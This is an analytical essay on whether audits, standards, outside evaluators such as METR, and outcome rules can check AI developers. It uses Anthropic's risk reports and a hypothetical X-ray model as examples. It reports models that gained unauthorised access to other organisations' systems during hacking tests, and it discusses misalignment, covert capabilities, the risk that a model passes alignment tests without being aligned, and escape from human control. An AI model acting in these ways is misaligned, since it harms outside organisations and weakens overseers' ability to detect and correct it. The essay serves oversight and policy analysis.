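In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

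The last point matters most, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. But an evaluator without authority can still have some effect. While gathering records to share with METR in August, Anthropic found a security incident that its own search had missed.

A company can also keep its conduct consistent with its documents by changing the documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but either way, an auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with its current policy would find no breach. The X-ray company has less room to do this because it can rewrite its retraining procedure but not EN 18286.

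Software can enforce some rules without an auditor. Nirujan and colleagues describe pipelines that turn written requirements into automatic checks and block a release when required evidence is missing. Such a check could have stopped the two unreviewed changes. It can confirm that the clinical lead's approval is on file, but not that the lead read the test results.

### Whether the processes catch harmful failures

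Many of the standards' requirements address failures that engineers have seen repeatedly. Version records, for example, let the X-ray company trace the wrong labels to 171 hospitals. The November 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues is the most direct attempt to survey the evidence on how well such controls work in live use. It covers "responsible AI" in production, which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety.

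The team searched six databases and found 2,590 records, or 2,131 without duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts, they read 455 in full and kept 29. They found 11 more studies by following citations and four more by checking the programmes of ten conferences, workshops and tracks, for a total of 44.

The two screeners often disagreed about which papers to keep. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full papers. A kappa of 0 means that two people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If each screener had wanted to keep 68 of the 455 papers, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that both had picked only about 26 of the same papers. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair might well have ended up with a noticeably different set of 44 papers.

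For that reason, the review's exact counts deserve little weight. Its overall finding is probably more reliable: few of the studies tested their tools in realistic production. The screeners favoured papers with detailed implementations and evaluations, so the tools in the papers they left out have probably been tested even less.

Unconnected controls, the review's other main finding, make alarms hard to interpret. If one tool monitors the incoming data, another serves the model and a third stores approvals, an engineer may be unable to tell whether an alarm comes from a broken data feed, a worse model or a real change in the patients. The X-ray company could have every control that EN 18286 requires and still have this problem, because an auditor can confirm each one separately.

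Coverage is also uneven across the stages of a model's life cycle. Nirujan and colleagues map their studies onto nine stages, counting some studies at several. Deployment has 34 entries and monitoring has 30, but data labelling has only one. The fault in dataset B was in its labelling, and a radiologist found it by chance.

Developers also tend to leave out the controls that take the most work. One study in the review, of 53,925 open-source repositories, found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more than tools for detecting drift. Another looked at 85 projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The projects' logs mostly recorded ordinary technical details and rarely included results for subgroups, where a model's failure on elderly patients, for example, would show up. Few open-source projects have a regulator, so companies subject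 to the AI Act may do better.

Although the evidence that standards help is weak, it does not show that they have no benefit. Better evidence would require comparing companies that follow a standard with companies that do not.

### Certification and incident rates

No study yet seems to link ISO/IEC 42001 certification to fewer AI incidents. The standard was published only in December 2023, and the study would have to be large. If an average supplier of medical AI had one serious incident a year and certification reduced that by 20%, researchers would need records covering about 350 company-years with certification and another 350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result could still mislead, because a certified company has a procedure for reporting incidents and may report a larger share of them.

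ISO 9001, an older, general quality standard, offers a rough comparison. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched nearly 1,000 companies in California to see what happened after some adopted it. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

A standard aimed at safety seems to have done more. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for protecting workers that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Certified US workplaces already had fewer injuries than others beforehand, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. After allowing for this, the researchers still found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth.

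Both studies measured harm to workers. A company bears some of the cost when its own staff are hurt, but a supplier may never hear about a patient with a collapsed lung whose scan waited too long. ISO 9001 may also be the closer comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's AI aims in general and doesn't target a single type of harm.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared FDA inspections of medical device factories with later recalls. Recalls became more likely when the same investigator returned to the same factory, perhaps because inspectors look less carefully at a place they know. This is a reason to rotate auditors, and suggests that companies with equally clean audit records may not be equally safe.

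### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A low level of risk does not show that the safeguards work, because the risk may be low for another reason. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from eight claims that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious damage unnoticed. Other claims are about safeguards, which Anthropic considers "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about.

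METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

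The X-ray company could be in a similar position. If a hospital reads every scan within the hour, patients there come to little harm however badly the model works. An inspector who visited only that hospital could correctly conclude that the risk there was low, but would learn almost nothing about the company's monitoring.

METR had relied on similar grounds before. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities and partly because of experience with earlier models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is reasonable evidence against obvious failures but much weaker evidence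 against hidden ones. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different argument about AI automating research and development and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The better access therefore helped readers less than it helped METR, because they cannot check the reasoning for themselves.

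### Whether they catch failures in time

Audits are too infrequent to protect patients directly. Suppose the X-ray model's miss rate doubles at a random point between two yearly audits, and nobody notices until the second one. The delay would average six months, during which the model would miss about 500 extra urgent scans. Standards therefore require the company to do its own monitoring, which could detect the same change within a week or two if radiologists supply the answers promptly. An auditor can usefully check whether that monitoring works, perhaps by planting a fault and timing the response.

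Even companies that monitor heavily find some failures late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

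Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It had chosen a quick method to disclose them soon, and the search missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident. That incident dated from January and took about seven months to find. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found no further cases as serious.

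The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another, longer failure. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks.

Late discovery still has some value, because Anthropic could notify the affected organisations and correct the configuration. Whether discovery comes in time depends on how fast the harm develops. The same seven-month delay might be acceptable for a slow decline in report quality but not for collapsed lungs.

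Some of the delay is avoidable. Nirujan and colleagues describe Assess-AI, a monitoring registry run by the American College of Radiology. A language model extracts the diagnosis from radiologists' de-identified reports. The registry compares this diagnosis with the imaging model's output, and hospital staff examine the disagreements. The X-ray company could use something similar to avoid waiting for each hospital to compile a monthly list. It would still have to wait for the radiologist's report, and the language model would sometimes misread one.

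### Whether the evidence fits the current version

A three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would span 12 of the X-ray company's quarterly releases. Defenders of the certificate can argue that it concerns how the company makes and checks its versions, so a new model does not make it out of date as long as the company keeps working that way.

This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on the second premise. A certificate for the company's process is useful evidence about release 12 if the process reliably catches bad updates. If nobody knows how reliable the process is, the hospital needs test results for release 12 itself.

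Outside reviews of a particular model go out of date much faster. METR's October review of Anthropic's report appeared 97 days after 15 July, the cutoff date for models in the report, and its second review appeared 113 days after the cutoff. With a delay that long, a review would usually reach the X-ray company's customers after the next release had replaced the version it described.

The reason for METR's conclusion was also likely to weaken with time, because it depended on limits on capability that developers are trying to remove. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its own argument. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

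Descriptions of models and datasets can also go out of date. Nirujan and colleagues found that this happens when people write them by hand after development is finished. One tool they cover, DocML, prompts developers to write documentation as they work and links it to the code. This should help with facts such as the list of supported scanners, but not with changes at a hospital.

The tools that produce the evidence can also change. One study in the review found that language models used as judges gave different verdicts when the researchers rearranged the prompts and examples without changing their meaning. If a supplier updates the judge that grades the X-ray company's draft reports, the measured error rate could fall from 4% to 3% even though the drafts are no better, so the company has to record the judge's version with every result.

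### Three views of what to require

People who accept most of these doubts still disagree about what regulators should ask for.

The first view is that **process standards are the necessary base**. Nobody can tell which model a test result belongs to without version records, and an inspector has nothing to dispute if the model's limits aren't documented. Processes also carry over from one product to the next, and a small company can learn them from a standard without employing a safety engineer. The injury study suggests that process standards can reduce harm when they focus on it. People who hold this view need only believe that other approaches fail without compliance, not that compliance proves safety.

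Supporters of the second view hold that **a product-specific safety argument is necessary**. Even if all four premises were true, they would not establish whether 1,000 missed scans a year is acceptable. The company expected the model to miss those scans, so no process fails when it does. Someone has to argue that the benefit to other patients outweighs the delays, given the particular hospitals' backlog and number of radiologists. A general standard cannot contain that argument, though it can require the company to make one.

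The main weakness of this view is that an argument is only as good as its evidence and reviewers. Anthropic's report set out its claims and sub-claims clearly, and METR still found the case inadequate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. She argues that safety standards cannot develop if people must rely on judgements they cannot inspect.

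On the third view, **regulators should set outcomes and leave methods open**. A regulator could limit the X-ray model's miss rate to 3% on every type of scanner and let the company decide how to meet that limit. This focuses effort on results and allows better methods, such as shadow running instead of a long canary release. Outcome rules also expose a company whose model performs poorly even though its records are perfect.

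Limits on outcomes work only when someone can measure the outcome before too many people are hurt. An inspector could check a 3% limit on the X-ray model's miss rate every month. A limit of one death per 100,000 scans would be much harder to check. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 scans without a death to support a claim that it met the limit, and somebody would have to establish whether a delayed diagnosis had caused each death. Such limits don't work for the loss-of-control risks that concern Cotra, because nobody can safely wait for the outcome.

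For the X-ray model, the outcome rule is the best way to regulate the miss rate, provided that hospitals have to report the answers. It works poorly for the 100 missed scans a year that cannot wait 12 hours, because what happens to those patients depends on ward doctors' phone calls, which the miss rate doesn't measure. For those scans, the regulator should ask for a safety argument and send someone to a few hospitals to check it. Both the rule and the safety argument depend on records of which release each hospital was running, so some process requirements are unavoidable. But a regulator with a limited budget would protect more patients by checking the miss rate and the phone calls than by adding another audit of the management system.
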